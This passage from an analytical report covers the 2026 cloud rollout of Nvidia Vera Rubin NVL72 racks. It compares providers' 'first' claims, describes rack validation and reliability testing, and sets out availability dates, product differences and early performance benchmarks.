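| 1 June | CoreWeave | "first AI cloud provider" with a "fully validated and operational" rack |
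| Later in June | CoreWeave | "first cloud provider to bring up and validate" the system |
| 21 July | Nvidia, about CoreWeave | "first AI cloud to bring up and validate" the system |

Microsoft's claim is the earliest by about eleven weeks. Chief executive Satya Nadella made it on X, as Converge Digest reported at the time, and Microsoft (2026) repeated it on its news site. On 16 March, Microsoft (2026) added that the rack was in its laboratories and that the company would install the system in its Azure data centers "over the next few months". Nvidia backed the claim that day, when Huang mentioned Azure's rack in his keynote.

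CoreWeave's original wording is compatible with this, because Microsoft is a hyperscaler, not an AI cloud. CoreWeave also claimed to have finished validating its rack, whereas Microsoft had said only that it had started one up to validate it. Microsoft may have finished before June but didn't announce it.

The later version, which drops the word "AI", is partly wrong. CoreWeave claimed to have brought up a rack before any other cloud, but Microsoft had done that in March. CoreWeave may still have been the first cloud of any kind to complete validation. Nvidia went back to the narrower "AI cloud" in July.

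In CoreWeave's press release, Michael Dell spoke of bringing up "the first NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 rack", but that can't be literally true if Microsoft had one running in March. Dell may have been the first large server maker to ship one to a customer, since Microsoft didn't disclose who built its rack. Dell made a similar claim in 2025, when it announced that it was first to ship the GB300, also to CoreWeave.

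Being the first provider to start up a rack matters little to customers. It gives the provider more time to prepare, but doesn't determine how many racks it will receive or when it can rent them out.

### Five clouds had running racks by late July

On 21 July Nvidia published a list of partners with Vera Rubin racks running. The list now names CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. Nvidia seems to have added Nebius later, because two reports from 22 July, including *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026), give only the other four. It probably did so on 24 July, when it announced that Nebius had received its first rack.

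The table shows when each of these companies first appeared with Vera Rubin hardware. It also includes Meta and Amazon, the two largest buyers missing from the list.

| Company | First public sign of the hardware | Position in late July |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | March, a rack in its laboratory | Racks running |
| CoreWeave | 31 May, a rack from Dell | Racks running, first speed test published |
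| Oracle | June, pictures of a rack | Racks running |
| Google Cloud | July | Racks running, one startup testing |
| Nebius | July, a rack in Finland | First rack running |
| Meta | July, on Nvidia's list of shipments | No running rack announced |
| Amazon (AWS) | August, a GPU and a separate CPU server | Not on Nvidia's list |

Google had gone furthest in letting an outside company use the hardware, though the use was limited and experimental. Its first Vera Rubin system was running for Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup that trains AI through trial and error in simulated environments. Cofounder Lasse Espeholt said Google and Nvidia had given the startup "early access" and that it was "already testing" its infrastructure.

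Nebius was at an earlier stage. Nvidia described the rack in Finland as the first of many and said Nebius had received early access to check the whole system "before customers run their workloads". CoreWeave's rack had served the same purpose in June.

Mitchell was too early in calling the July news the "commercial arrival" of the system. Nvidia didn't say how many racks any of the five clouds had, and its date for production shipments was still in the future.

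At a press briefing at Nvidia's headquarters, probably on 20 July, Buck gave a slightly different list. He told reporters that systems were shipping to OpenAI, CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Meta and Dell, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*. This list omitted Oracle, which Nvidia counted a day later among the companies with running racks. OpenAI, Meta and Dell were on the shipping list only. A company can receive a system before getting it running, and neither list was necessarily complete.

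The Next Web, which relied partly on Bloomberg, also reported that OpenAI planned to use Vera Rubin "at scale" in the third quarter. The calendar quarter ends about a week after fall begins, so that reading is hard to reconcile with production shipments in the fall. Nvidia's third fiscal quarter, which ran until 25 October, would fit better. The Next Web added that volume shipments to all the named customers were "still ahead".

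### Amazon and Meta

Amazon was behind the other large clouds, although Nvidia had said in January that AWS would be among the first to deploy the system. On 27 August, Nvidia (2026) announced that AWS had received its first Vera CPU server and its first "Vera Rubin GPU". Buck had hand-delivered both to AWS in Seattle.

The handover came five months after Microsoft had started up a complete rack, and AWS received only a GPU. It was partly a publicity event, held the day after the two companies announced plans for 2 million additional Nvidia GPUs at AWS, and AWS engineers may have worked with test hardware elsewhere. But Nvidia described the units it handed over as AWS's first, so AWS almost certainly had no rack of its own in June.

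Meta's position is less clear. In March, Particle News' *Nvidia details Vera Rubin AI rack with 10x performance per watt*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, said Meta planned to deploy the system by 2027. Buck's statement in July suggests that Meta was receiving hardware well before then, but he didn't say whether this was a single test rack or the start of a larger order. Meta's absence from the list of running racks may mean little, because every company on it is a cloud provider and Meta mainly runs its own services.

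### The AI developers received CPUs, not racks

Reports about early deliveries also mention Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division (which Nvidia calls SpaceXAI), but the servers Buck delivered to them and to Oracle in May had Vera CPUs and no Rubin GPUs. Nvidia sells the Vera CPU on its own as well as in the NVL72.

Such a server runs the ordinary programs that AI agents call, but it can't replace a rack of GPUs for training or running a large model. SpaceXAI was evaluating the CPU for simulations used in training. Oracle put its server in a center where customers try out hardware.

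These were also trial units. In a separate release on 31 May, Nvidia (2026) described the three AI developers as "planning to adopt" the CPU. Oracle had more definite plans to install hundreds of thousands of Vera CPUs, starting in 2026. Nvidia called Oracle the first cloud to deploy Vera "at hyperscale", but the post that said this was about the delivery of one server.

Sources give different months for the first deliveries of Vera CPUs. May is correct, because Nvidia published its account of the deliveries on 18 May and Tarre (2026) reported them the next day in *Nvidia delivers first Vera CPUs to Anthropic & OpenAI*. 郑 (2026) dated them to June in *英伟达披露Vera Rubin最新进展，芯片已交付OpenAI等企业*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The mistake may come from the Taipei keynote, where Huang named Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Oracle as early users of the CPU. The Next Web's *NVIDIA names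 Anthropic and OpenAI among first users of its Vera chip* reported this as news from Monday, 1 June.

The similar names cause a more serious confusion. In its July article, The Next Web wrote that Huang had declared the Vera Rubin "platform" to be in full production and had named the same four companies as "early recipients". Readers could easily conclude that all four had received Vera Rubin racks by early June. Of the four, only Oracle showed a rack that month, and it was delivered separately from the CPU server Oracle had received in May.

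## How a delivered rack is made ready for use

A new rack cannot run customers' work on the day it arrives, because technicians first have to connect power and cooling water, load matching software onto every tray, and test the rack alone and then as part of a cluster. CoreWeave has described this work in the most detail, but its accounts are marketing, as are most of the others, which come from Nvidia and the server makers. Microsoft, Oracle and Google gave no test procedures or results when they announced their first racks.

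Testing matters because a large job may use all 72 GPUs at once. If one GPU fails during training, the other 71 have to wait, and the job usually restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures, describes checkpoints saved every three hours. At that interval, a failure would lose an hour and a half of work on average, which is 108 GPU-hours for a job on one rack and 10,800 for a job on a hundred.

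### Power, water and leaks

Shipping can damage a two-ton rack full of coolant pipes and dense electronics, so ASUS, a Taiwanese server maker, sends its version of the Vera Rubin NVL72 in vibration-damping packaging on air-cushioned transport. The room also has to be ready. Data Centre Magazine (2026) described a reference design for Vera Rubin racks that uses a 480-volt supply and that its designers had tested entirely in computer simulations.

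NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist*, written for the GB200 and GB300, starts with an inventory of each rack's trays and the eight power shelves that supply them with electricity. Technicians also check that the site has enough power and cooling and that every cable is in place. Unstable power can make a rack shut down to protect itself, which ASUS warns can halt a training run that takes days or weeks.

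Water cooling adds the risk of leaks. Water flows through every compute tray, and the trays have no fans, so they can't run for long once the flow stops. Several racks may share one pumping unit, so a leak in one rack can force staff to shut off the others too.

CoreWeave fits each rack with Valvey, a motorized valve assembly controlled by software. It measures the coolant's flow, temperature and pressure, and detects leaks. If something goes wrong, it can automatically shut off the rack's coolant while other racks on the same loop keep running. Staff can also use it to isolate a rack for repairs. The rack's 72 GPUs still have to stop when the valve closes, so Valvey can't save the job running on them.

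A second device, Racky, sits at the top of the rack and gathers readings from the power, cooling and environmental sensors. CoreWeave's other software can monitor and control the rack through Racky. A program called the Rack LifeCycle Controller runs the longer procedures, and Valvey carries out the cooling steps.

CoreWeave advertises Valvey and Racky as patent-pending and available only in its cloud, but other operators have similar equipment. At Hot Chips (2025), the operator of an earlier liquid-cooled rack described a controller in each rack that regulates the flow of liquid. Leak sensors were placed in the trays, in the rack and on the floor, and the controller's response depended on the leak's location and severity. CoreWeave's descriptions of Valvey don't include a false-alarm rate, which matters because a false alarm could stop 72 GPUs.

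### What passing "L11" means

Before the main tests, technicians update the firmware, the low-level software built into each component. On a GB200 or GB300 compute tray, Nvidia's checklist starts with the management controller, a small computer that monitors the tray and switches it on and off. Technicians then cut the power completely, restore it, update the rest of the tray and cut the power again. Skipping a power cut can leave the old version running or the controller in an inconsistent state. The switch trays have their own sequence, and all nine need the same firmware versions. According to ASUS, conflicting versions can disrupt temperature readings and cooling control.

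The rack then goes through diagnostics, and CoreWeave's rack passed a set known as "L11 diags". The name comes from a 12-level scale that server makers use for stages of manufacturing. According to a SemiAnalysis thread reproduced in PulseAugur's *SemiAnalysis explains L11 diags for server rack readiness*, L10 means that a single server works, L11 that a whole rack works, and L12 that the entire cluster works. The exact scope varies between manufacturers, according to GIGABYTE's *Server Manufacturing Levels*. "L11" is therefore not an Nvidia certificate, although Nvidia supplies many of the test programs.

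ASUS has published its process for taking Vera Rubin from L10 to L11. Its engineers check the components, firmware and remote controls, then switch the equipment off and on repeatedly and run it under heavy load. Finally, they run Nvidia's diagnostic programs and measure the data speed between GPUs. If a test fails, they find the cause, fix it and test again before moving to the next stage.

The step from L10 to L11 is a big one for this kind of rack. Each of the 18 compute trays is a separate computer with its own operating system, and each can work on its own before they all work together as one machine. SemiAnalysis pointed out that L11 covers the software channels that let GPUs in different trays share memory over NVLink. A weak NVLink connection may not stop the rack, but it can slow the whole job.

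ASUS runs all these tests before the rack leaves the factory. If Dell does the same, CoreWeave was repeating tests that its rack had already passed, mainly to catch damage from transport and faults in the new connections. That would make Mentat's figure of six and a half hours from truck to passed diagnostics more plausible but also less impressive, since Dell would have done much of the difficult work.

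Other published times cover different parts of the work. ASUS says its automated software can deploy a GB200 or GB300 rack in about 30 minutes, while CoreWeave's *Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production* says the company needed "a matter of weeks" to bring the GB300 into its cloud services.

### The 147-hour test

Diagnostics that finish within a day can miss faults that appear only after long periods of heat and heavy load. A longer stress test, such as the 147-hour one that Mentat reported, can catch them. That figure comes from a single article, so it is less certain than the L11 result. CoreWeave's *What Comes Next* mentions a two-week run that simulates production but doesn't say whether every rack goes through it. The 147-hour and two-week runs could be different tests, perhaps one for a rack and one for a cluster.

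The test load can be artificial or a real model. When CoreWeave demonstrated its first GB200 rack, it began with a standard test in which all 72 GPUs combine their numbers and each receives the result, as they do constantly during training. In July 2026, Roach reported seeing a Vera Rubin rack run OpenAI workloads at Nvidia's own test site (*Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*).

A rough calculation suggests that a clean 147-hour run is only weak evidence that a rack is reliable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 older GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, the usual number in that generation, 72 GPUs would have one interruption about every 48 days. A rack with that rate would run for 147 hours without a fault about 88% of the time, and one that failed three times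 as often would still do so about two-thirds of the time.

The test can therefore catch a seriously defective rack, but passing it once does little to show whether a rack is average or somewhat worse. A longer test would reveal more, but 147 hours already use almost 10,600 GPU-hours that CoreWeave could otherwise rent out. Finding a fault in the factory is cheaper, and Gayton (2026), in *Dell and CoreWeave focus on AI infrastructure reliability*, reported in October that the two companies were moving hardware diagnostics to an earlier stage.

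### Joining the cluster

According to SemiAnalysis, CoreWeave's first rack had no scale-out network when it passed its diagnostics, so it could work as one machine but not yet share a job with other racks. "Fully validated" in June therefore meant that the rack had passed L11 and still had to pass L12.

In CoreWeave's design, each Rubin GPU gets 1.6 terabits per second of network bandwidth through its two network cards. Customers can choose InfiniBand, the default for most clusters, or Ethernet, which CoreWeave suggests for larger ones. The Ethernet version is "multi-plane", with several parallel networks that each carry part of a GPU's traffic. If a switch in one plane fails, the GPU loses some bandwidth but stays connected. The design is also "non-blocking", so all GPUs can in principle send at full speed at once.

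In its 1 June press release, CoreWeave put this network's maximum size at "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" in two layers of switches. In a technical post later that month, it put the maximum at "over 120K".

The lower number fits the hardware well. The switch in the post handles 102.4 terabits per second, enough for 128 connections at 800 gigabits or 512 at 200. Each switch in the lower layer uses half its connections for GPUs and half for the upper layer. A plane can therefore connect at most half the square of the number of connections per switch, or 8,192 GPUs at 800 gigabits and 131,072 at 200. CoreWeave may thus be splitting each GPU's 1.6 terabits across eight planes of 200 gigabits, though it hasn't published the number of planes.

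"Over 120K" is the better figure to use because the post describes CoreWeave's own network, whereas the press release attributes its larger figure to Nvidia's Ethernet architecture in general. Both figures are design limits. CoreWeave had shown one rack, and a cluster of 120,000 GPUs would need nearly 1,700.

Joining racks creates many new places for faults. Technicians may connect cables to the wrong ports, and links may drop data or run slowly. Nvidia's checklist for Grace Blackwell therefore includes testing bandwidth and delay on every network and checking whether traffic switches to a backup path when a link fails.

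Some links will fail later anyway. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites production figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches failed each month. A hundred Vera Rubin racks have 14,400 network cards, so at the same rate, and assuming one link per card, about eight links would fail each month. NVIDIA claims that its newest optical switches run ten times as long between interruptions as switches with plug-in optical modules, and lists CoreWeave and Oracle among the first adopters.

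### Handing the rack to the scheduler

The last step is to register the rack with a scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which GPUs. CoreWeave combines two common schedulers, Kubernetes and Slurm, in a product called SUNK.

A scheduler that treats all GPUs alike could split a 72-GPU job between two racks, and traffic between the two halves would have to use the much slower scale-out network. To prevent this, NVIDIA gives the GPUs in a Grace Blackwell rack a shared identifier that marks them as one NVLink group. CoreWeave has passed such labels on to its scheduling software since the GB200, and for Vera Rubin it again keeps jobs within one group whenever possible.

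The software also has to take faulty hardware out of service. One slow GPU can hold back the other 71, so CoreWeave monitors for these "stragglers" as well as for complete failures. If a compute tray fails, the rack still has 68 working GPUs, but a job that needs all 72 has to wait or move to another rack.

According to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, an independent review of GPU clouds, replacements are harder for CoreWeave than for some rivals because it rents out whole physical machines, which take longer to prepare for a new user than virtual ones. CoreWeave therefore built its own controllers to provision, repair and replace these machines.

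Customers can try their own jobs in a CoreWeave test lab before they commit to a cluster. Regular work on Vera Rubin followed in the fall. Jin (2026) reported on 3 October, in *Покупать физический сервер необязательно*, that the startup Cognition was already using CoreWeave's new racks for its coding agent Devin.

### How often the hardware fails

Vera Rubin is too new to have a long independent record, and the reliability figures that CoreWeave publishes are for older GPUs. For long training jobs on Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, CoreWeave reports up to 96% "goodput", the share of time a system spends on useful work. It calls this figure an upper bound, not a guarantee. The figure is not unusual, as the 32,000-GPU job described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* reached 95 to 97% on a similar measure, effective training time.

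Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in that job. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory was the most common cause, at 23%. Rubin uses a newer and much faster version of this memory, and nobody outside the industry knows yet how reliable it will be.

A buyer can't assume that a newer GPU will fail less often. *What Comes Next*, published by CoreWeave in a series with Nvidia, says that resilience improves with each Nvidia generation, but *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that Hopper's H100 GPU ran less than a third as long between memory errors as its predecessor, the A100. The H100 is also much faster, so it does more work between errors than this comparison suggests.

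Two independent records from 2026 probably concern Blackwell, because both list a fault code that Nvidia introduced with Blackwell's version of NVLink. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a training run on 504 GPUs, which could be seven NVL72 racks or 63 ordinary eight-GPU servers. NVLink errors made up five of the logged GPU failures, or 29%. The paper cites 1.7% for older clusters at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. But the log covered only faults that the GPUs report themselves, while ByteDance also counted other kinds, and five cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

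The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) traces most NVLink faults to the switches. Vera Rubin has 36 switch chips per rack instead of 18, so twice as many can fail, but each carries only a thirty-sixth of a GPU's NVLink traffic. If Nvidia's software reroutes data around a failed chip, as promised, the rack should keep running at a slightly lower speed.

When network cards failed in the Beam clusters, jobs froze instead of crashing, so the GPUs could sit idle until the failure was detected. In one large reinforcement learning deployment, automated recovery resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures.

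## When customers could rent Vera Rubin systems

CoreWeave began renting out Vera Rubin racks around 1 October 2026, and Amazon followed on 1 December. Google had planned to make its version available in November, and Microsoft's was still in preview that month. A few selected customers got access earlier, the first by July.

### Early access at Google, a first rack at Nebius

Google rents out its Vera Rubin systems under the name A5X. It announced the product at its Next conference in Las Vegas in April, according to Nvidia. Google Cloud did not give a release month then, but promised to be among the first to offer Vera Rubin "when it becomes available later this year".

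The first A5X instance was running by 21 July for Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup. An instance is the unit a cloud provider rents out, either a whole computer or part of one. In Google's Grace Blackwell products, an instance is one compute tray with four GPUs. If A5X works the same way, Ineffable may have started with as little as one tray, an eighteenth of a rack.

"Early access" meant that Google and Nvidia had chosen Ineffable to use the hardware months before other companies could order it. Cofounder Lasse Espeholt told Nvidia that the startup was "up and running almost immediately" and was testing its infrastructure. Ineffable was therefore checking whether its training software worked on the new machine before a full-scale training run. Nvidia didn't disclose the size, length or price of the arrangement.

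Ineffable was a useful first tester because its method puts heavy demands on every part of the rack. CPUs typically run much of the simulation in which its AI agents learn, and GPUs use the results to update the model, which then goes back into the simulation. A slow connection anywhere in this loop leaves processors idle. Founder David Silver, who had led the development of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, later singled out the fast link between the Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs as an advantage.

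Nebius received a rack in Finland in July to check its hardware and software, and was not yet serving customers on it. The phrase "global availability" in Nvidia's headline about the deployment referred to Nebius's plan to offer the system in both Europe and the United States, not to general availability. Nvidia gave no date for opening the system to customers, and it is unclear when Nebius began renting the racks out.

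### CoreWeave opens first

On or around 1 October, CoreWeave announced at its Fully Connected conference in San Francisco that Vera Rubin NVL72 was available in its cloud. The first customer was Cognition, which develops the coding agent Devin. *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that Cognition had already started up its cluster in early September, a little over three months after CoreWeave's first rack arrived.

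Cognition used the cluster to run SWE-2, its model that writes code for Devin, and to do reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. It also measured the speed of both, in what CoreWeave described as the first inference benchmark a customer had run on Vera Rubin. Cognition had gone further than Ineffable had in July, when Ineffable was still trying out its infrastructure.

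CoreWeave sells the racks under Nvidia's name. Existing customers can manage them with the tools they use for GB200 and GB300 racks, so a company that has already adapted its software to a 72-GPU rack has less to change. Product chief Chen Goldberg said CoreWeave's engineering was meant to let customers put new racks into production within days. That is the customer's setup time once a rack is ready, and CoreWeave's own preparation had taken about four months from the first test rack.

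It is less clear how easily other companies could get a rack in October. Patrizio described the system as available and named one customer. A cloud provider can open sales after it has already promised nearly all of its early supply to customers with contracts. CoreWeave's GB200 sales also seem to have begun with a small supply.

### Google's November date

Google and Nvidia announced around 21 October that A5X would become generally available in November. Reports differ on when it would reach Europe. *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, said A5X would open in Europe in November. *Google Cloud та NVIDIA оголосили про загальну доступність інфраструктури* (2026), from the Ukrainian trade site Компьютерное Обозрение, said it would open in November and expand to Europe afterward.

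The Ukrainian version seems more likely because it describes two steps, which a writer could easily merge into one when summarizing. It is harder to see how a simple European launch would turn into two steps. However, the Ukrainian article's headline says the companies had announced general availability, while its text puts the opening in the following month.

It is also unclear whether A5X opened on time. Google's monthly roundup, *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026), presents a storage machine called Z4M as the month's new type of Compute Engine instance. Its main hardware news is two new versions of the TPU, Google's own AI chip. A5X appears in neither place, though it would have fitted in both. This is weak evidence of a delay, since a roundup can leave things out. But the October announcement only gave a plan, so it doesn't show that customers could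 rent A5X in November.

By October, at least one outside company besides Ineffable had shown work on A5X. Компьютерное Обозрение reported that the advertising group WPP had demonstrated a design for a system of AI agents for creative work, though this was not regular commercial use. Tasks that had previously needed a cluster of several machines ran on a single A5X instance.

### Two previews at Microsoft

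Microsoft was the first cloud provider to run a rack, but it took eight months to reach a preview. It started the test rack in mid-March, as Converge Digest's *Microsoft Brings Up First NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 System* (2026) reported at the time. Microsoft (2026) dates the first production systems in its data centers to August, and ServerNews published chief executive Satya Nadella's pictures of racks being delivered and unpacked on 24 August.

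August is slightly earlier than the fall date Nvidia had given for production shipments. The first deliveries may have run a few weeks ahead of schedule, or Microsoft may have used "production" in a different sense from Nvidia, to distinguish racks in its data centers from the one in its laboratory.

The preview followed at Microsoft's Ignite conference, held from 17 to 20 November. Salvator (2026), in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs*, wrote that the companies were "expanding access" to Azure virtual machines on Vera Rubin NVL72, which suggests that some customers already had access. Salvator also called the offer a preview, so it was not yet on general sale.

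On 17 November Microsoft announced another preview on the same racks, this one for confidential computing, which hides customers' data from the cloud provider. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) calls it a "technology preview" and a first step toward future products. This preview is for customers who rent physical machines, while the one Salvator described is for those who rent virtual machines.

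The demonstration at Ignite was smaller than the title suggests. Microsoft designed it to run a model with 397 billion parameters on one compute tray with four Rubin GPUs. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits in the four GPUs' 1,150 gigabytes of memory. Before the model loads, an attestation check confirms that all four GPUs are in confidential mode. Such a test can show that the protection works inside one tray, but not that it works for a model spread across all 18 trays, which is harder and is what Nvidia advertises.

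### Nscale's racks and Oracle's CPUs

Nscale, a British AI cloud, switched on its first Vera Rubin racks around November. Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system* reported that Dell had supplied them and that Nscale expected to add more around the world in the coming months. Nscale didn't say which of its sites had received the racks. Telecompaper used "launch" to mean switching on the hardware, a stage CoreWeave had reached in late May, rather than starting rentals.

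Roach (2026), in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*, reported on 28 October that Oracle had made standalone Vera CPUs generally available in its cloud that month. They have no Rubin GPUs, so their launch doesn't show that Oracle had opened its NVL72 racks to customers.

It is unclear when Oracle opened its Vera Rubin systems to customers. It had shown a rack in June, so it had nearly as much time to prepare as CoreWeave. Roach also reported that Oracle planned clusters of Rubin GPUs attached to servers with two Intel Xeon 6 processors. These clusters would be a third product, without Vera CPUs.

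### Amazon's two P7 products

AWS made two Vera Rubin products generally available on 1 December, during its re:Invent conference. The P7-VeraRubin UltraServer is AWS's version of the NVL72 rack, and the P7-Rubin instance is a smaller server with Rubin GPUs. AWS had received its first Rubin GPU 96 days earlier, on 27 August.

Buck named Datadog, a software monitoring company, as a customer. Datadog trains its own models to spot faults in computer systems and investigate their causes. Its representative Julien Launay said Vera Rubin "will help us train and serve these models at greater scale". The future tense suggests Datadog had not yet moved its main work to the new hardware, so it is a weaker example of early use than Cognition.

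AWS didn't add the standalone Vera CPU at the same time. Buck wrote that AWS and Nvidia were still working to bring it to the cloud. Oracle was ahead of AWS on that product, and CoreWeave had announced support for it together with its racks in October.

### Whole racks, smaller servers and bare metal

These offers all use Rubin GPUs or Vera CPUs, but they suit different customers. They differ mainly in how many GPUs share a fast NVLink connection. A P7-VeraRubin UltraServer has 72. Buck recommends it for models with several trillion parameters, models that process very long texts and, when many racks are joined, training the largest models.

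A P7-Rubin instance almost certainly has eight GPUs. Buck says it computes 2.6 times as fast as AWS's P6-B300 instance, which has eight GPUs of the previous generation and reaches about 108 petaflops in dense 4-bit arithmetic. Eight Rubin GPUs reach 280 petaflops, about 2.6 times as much.

Eight Rubin GPUs have 2.3 terabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. This is consistent with Buck's advice that P7-Rubin suits models of up to about a trillion parameters. A much larger model has to be stored at lower precision or split between servers, which then communicate over the slower scale-out network.

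Nine of these eight-GPU servers have as many GPUs as one NVL72 rack, but each GPU can reach only seven others over NVLink, compared with 71 in the rack. Splitting one large model across all nine servers would therefore lose a lot of time on communication. Running a separate copy of a smaller model on each server would lose almost none, because each copy stays within its server.

A company can rent the smaller server without paying for 72 GPUs, and a fault affects fewer GPUs. The product name leaves out "Vera", which suggests that an Intel or AMD processor controls the GPUs. Most business software already runs on those processors. Vera uses the Arm design, so customers may have to rebuild some programs before moving to the full rack.

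Providers also differ in how much of the machine they let customers control. A virtual machine is a simulated computer created by provider software that runs directly on the hardware, while bare metal lets the customer's operating system run on the physical machine itself. Bare metal gives customers more control over drivers and performance settings, but they have to maintain and secure more of the software themselves.

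Google's A5X and CoreWeave's machines are bare metal, while Microsoft's main preview uses virtual machines. These terms describe how customers access the hardware, not how much they rent, so a bare-metal customer may rent a single tray or many racks.

Bare metal also changes whom the customer has to trust. In Microsoft's confidential preview, the protected area includes the customer's operating system but excludes Microsoft's staff and management tools. Microsoft can't read the data, but a flaw in the customer's operating system could expose it, so the customer has to check that system as carefully as the hardware. Google is taking a more cautious approach. ServerNews reported that Google would offer rack-wide confidential computing on bare-metal products such as A4X Max, which uses the older GB300 rack.

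### Regions and prices

When GB200 racks became generally available on AWS and CoreWeave, each company offered them in only one place. It is unclear how widely either company offered Vera Rubin on its first day. The location of the racks matters most to customers who must keep data in a particular country or who already store large amounts of it elsewhere.

Microsoft said in January that it had designed its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with racks like these in mind. The racks behind the November preview may be there, but Microsoft does not always offer a data center's location as a region that customers can select. In Europe, the only rack with a known location is the Nebius one in Finland. If the Ukrainian report is right, Google's expansion was still to come.

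Rental prices are even harder to compare. Large customers usually negotiate contracts for months or years, at rates that depend on the length and size of the commitment. A provider's public hourly price, if it has one, may be well above what those customers pay. For a full rack, each extra dollar per GPU-hour adds $72 an hour, or about $630,000 a year.

### Did the first clouds with racks also sell first?

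The table shows each provider's first known hardware and the start of open sales. The count for AWS begins with a single GPU because the arrival date of its first rack is unclear.

| Provider and product | First hardware | First customer or preview | Open sale | Months between first hardware and open sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, virtual machines | Mid-March | Preview in November | Still in preview on 19 November | More than 8 |
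| CoreWeave, Vera Rubin NVL72 | Late May | Cognition, early September | Around 1 October | About 4 |
| Oracle, NVL72 racks | June | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google Cloud, A5X | By 21 July | Ineffable Intelligence, by 21 July | Planned for November, opening unconfirmed | About 4 if on schedule |
| Nebius, NVL72 racks | July | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AWS, P7-VeraRubin and P7-Rubin | 27 August, one GPU | Datadog named at launch | 1 December | About 3 |
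| Nscale, NVL72 racks | Around November | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Microsoft is the clear exception. It had a rack about eleven weeks before the next company, but CoreWeave opened sales about seven weeks before Microsoft announced its preview. AWS opened sales about two weeks after that announcement. Among the other three companies, CoreWeave had hardware before AWS and sold first, and Google would fall between them if A5X opened in November. But three companies would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence that getting a rack early helps a company open sales sooner.

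Having a test rack early probably helped less than the table suggests, because no cloud provider could rent out many racks until Nvidia's partners delivered production systems. Those deliveries seem to have begun in August. Microsoft had a test rack five months before then, which gave its engineers more time to prepare but no additional racks to rent out. AWS started late but still reached open sale only two months after CoreWeave, compared with a five-month gap for the GB200.

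Conference schedules also affect the dates, because CoreWeave, Microsoft and AWS all announced at their own events. AWS had launched its GB300 racks at almost the same time a year earlier, on 2 December 2025, and Microsoft had announced its GB200 preview on 19 November 2024. A product may be ready weeks before the conference. Cognition, for example, had already used Vera Rubin for a month before CoreWeave's launch. A company may also announce a product when it has very little capacity.

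Microsoft took four months to move the GB200 from preview to general availability. At the same pace, Vera Rubin would become generally available on Azure in March 2027, a year after its first rack. It could happen sooner, since Microsoft already had production systems when the Vera Rubin preview began, whereas the GB200 preview relied on early units.

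## How much faster the racks are in practice

In most standard tests from September to November 2026, a Rubin GPU did 1.4 to 2.5 times as much work as a GPU in the GB300 rack. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt. Some tests show gains of that size, but under conditions that push the older rack close to its limit. The first of these tests also used year-old results for the slower GB200.

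### Nvidia's three claims

Nvidia makes three main performance claims for the rack, all in comparison with the GB200 NVL72:

- It produces up to ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt. The test model is Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, with prompts of about 32,000 tokens and answers of about 8,000.
- It cuts the cost per million tokens to a tenth, with the same model and lengths.
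- It needs a quarter of the GPUs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its sub-networks for each token. Nvidia's example has 10 trillion parameters and learns from 100 trillion tokens in one month.

The training figure is a projection, and Nvidia marks the two inference figures as subject to change. The footnotes don't include the speed at which each user receives the answer, and that speed strongly affects the result.

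Nvidia claims that training takes one-fourth as many GPUs as on the old racks, so a job that needed 1,000 would need 250. CoreWeave has worded the claim as "one-fourth fewer GPUs", which would mean 750.

### CoreWeave's test of July 2026

On 21 July, CoreWeave published the first speed measurement from a live rack. It ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and compared the result with a GB200 NVL72. CoreWeave reported that the new rack produced ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt when each user received tokens at the same speed on both racks.

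The text of CoreWeave's post doesn't give the interactivity target, the prompt length, the power draw or the number of tokens. Some of these details appeared elsewhere. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (Mujtaba, 2026) reproduced a chart showing 800,000 tokens per second per megawatt for Vera Rubin and 80,000 for the GB200. The headline gives "150MW" for both systems, but the 150 is almost certainly the interactivity, 150 tokens per second for each user. At the chart's rate, a 150-megawatt site would produce 12 million tokens per second even with the older racks.

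The SemiAnalysis article *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) gives more of the test conditions. Each request was a single question of about 8,000 tokens with an answer of about 1,000. The speed of 150 tokens per second was about 50% higher than that of the "fast mode" leading AI developers offered at the time. The rack was an engineering sample from Dell without a scale-out network. SemiAnalysis had not verified the measurements itself.

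The GB200 result dated from 2025, so the test compared a new rack with an old one running year-old software. Ibarra and colleagues considered this fair in one respect, since both racks were at an early stage when tested and Vera Rubin's software would improve too. But a company choosing between them in July 2026 would have run current software on either.

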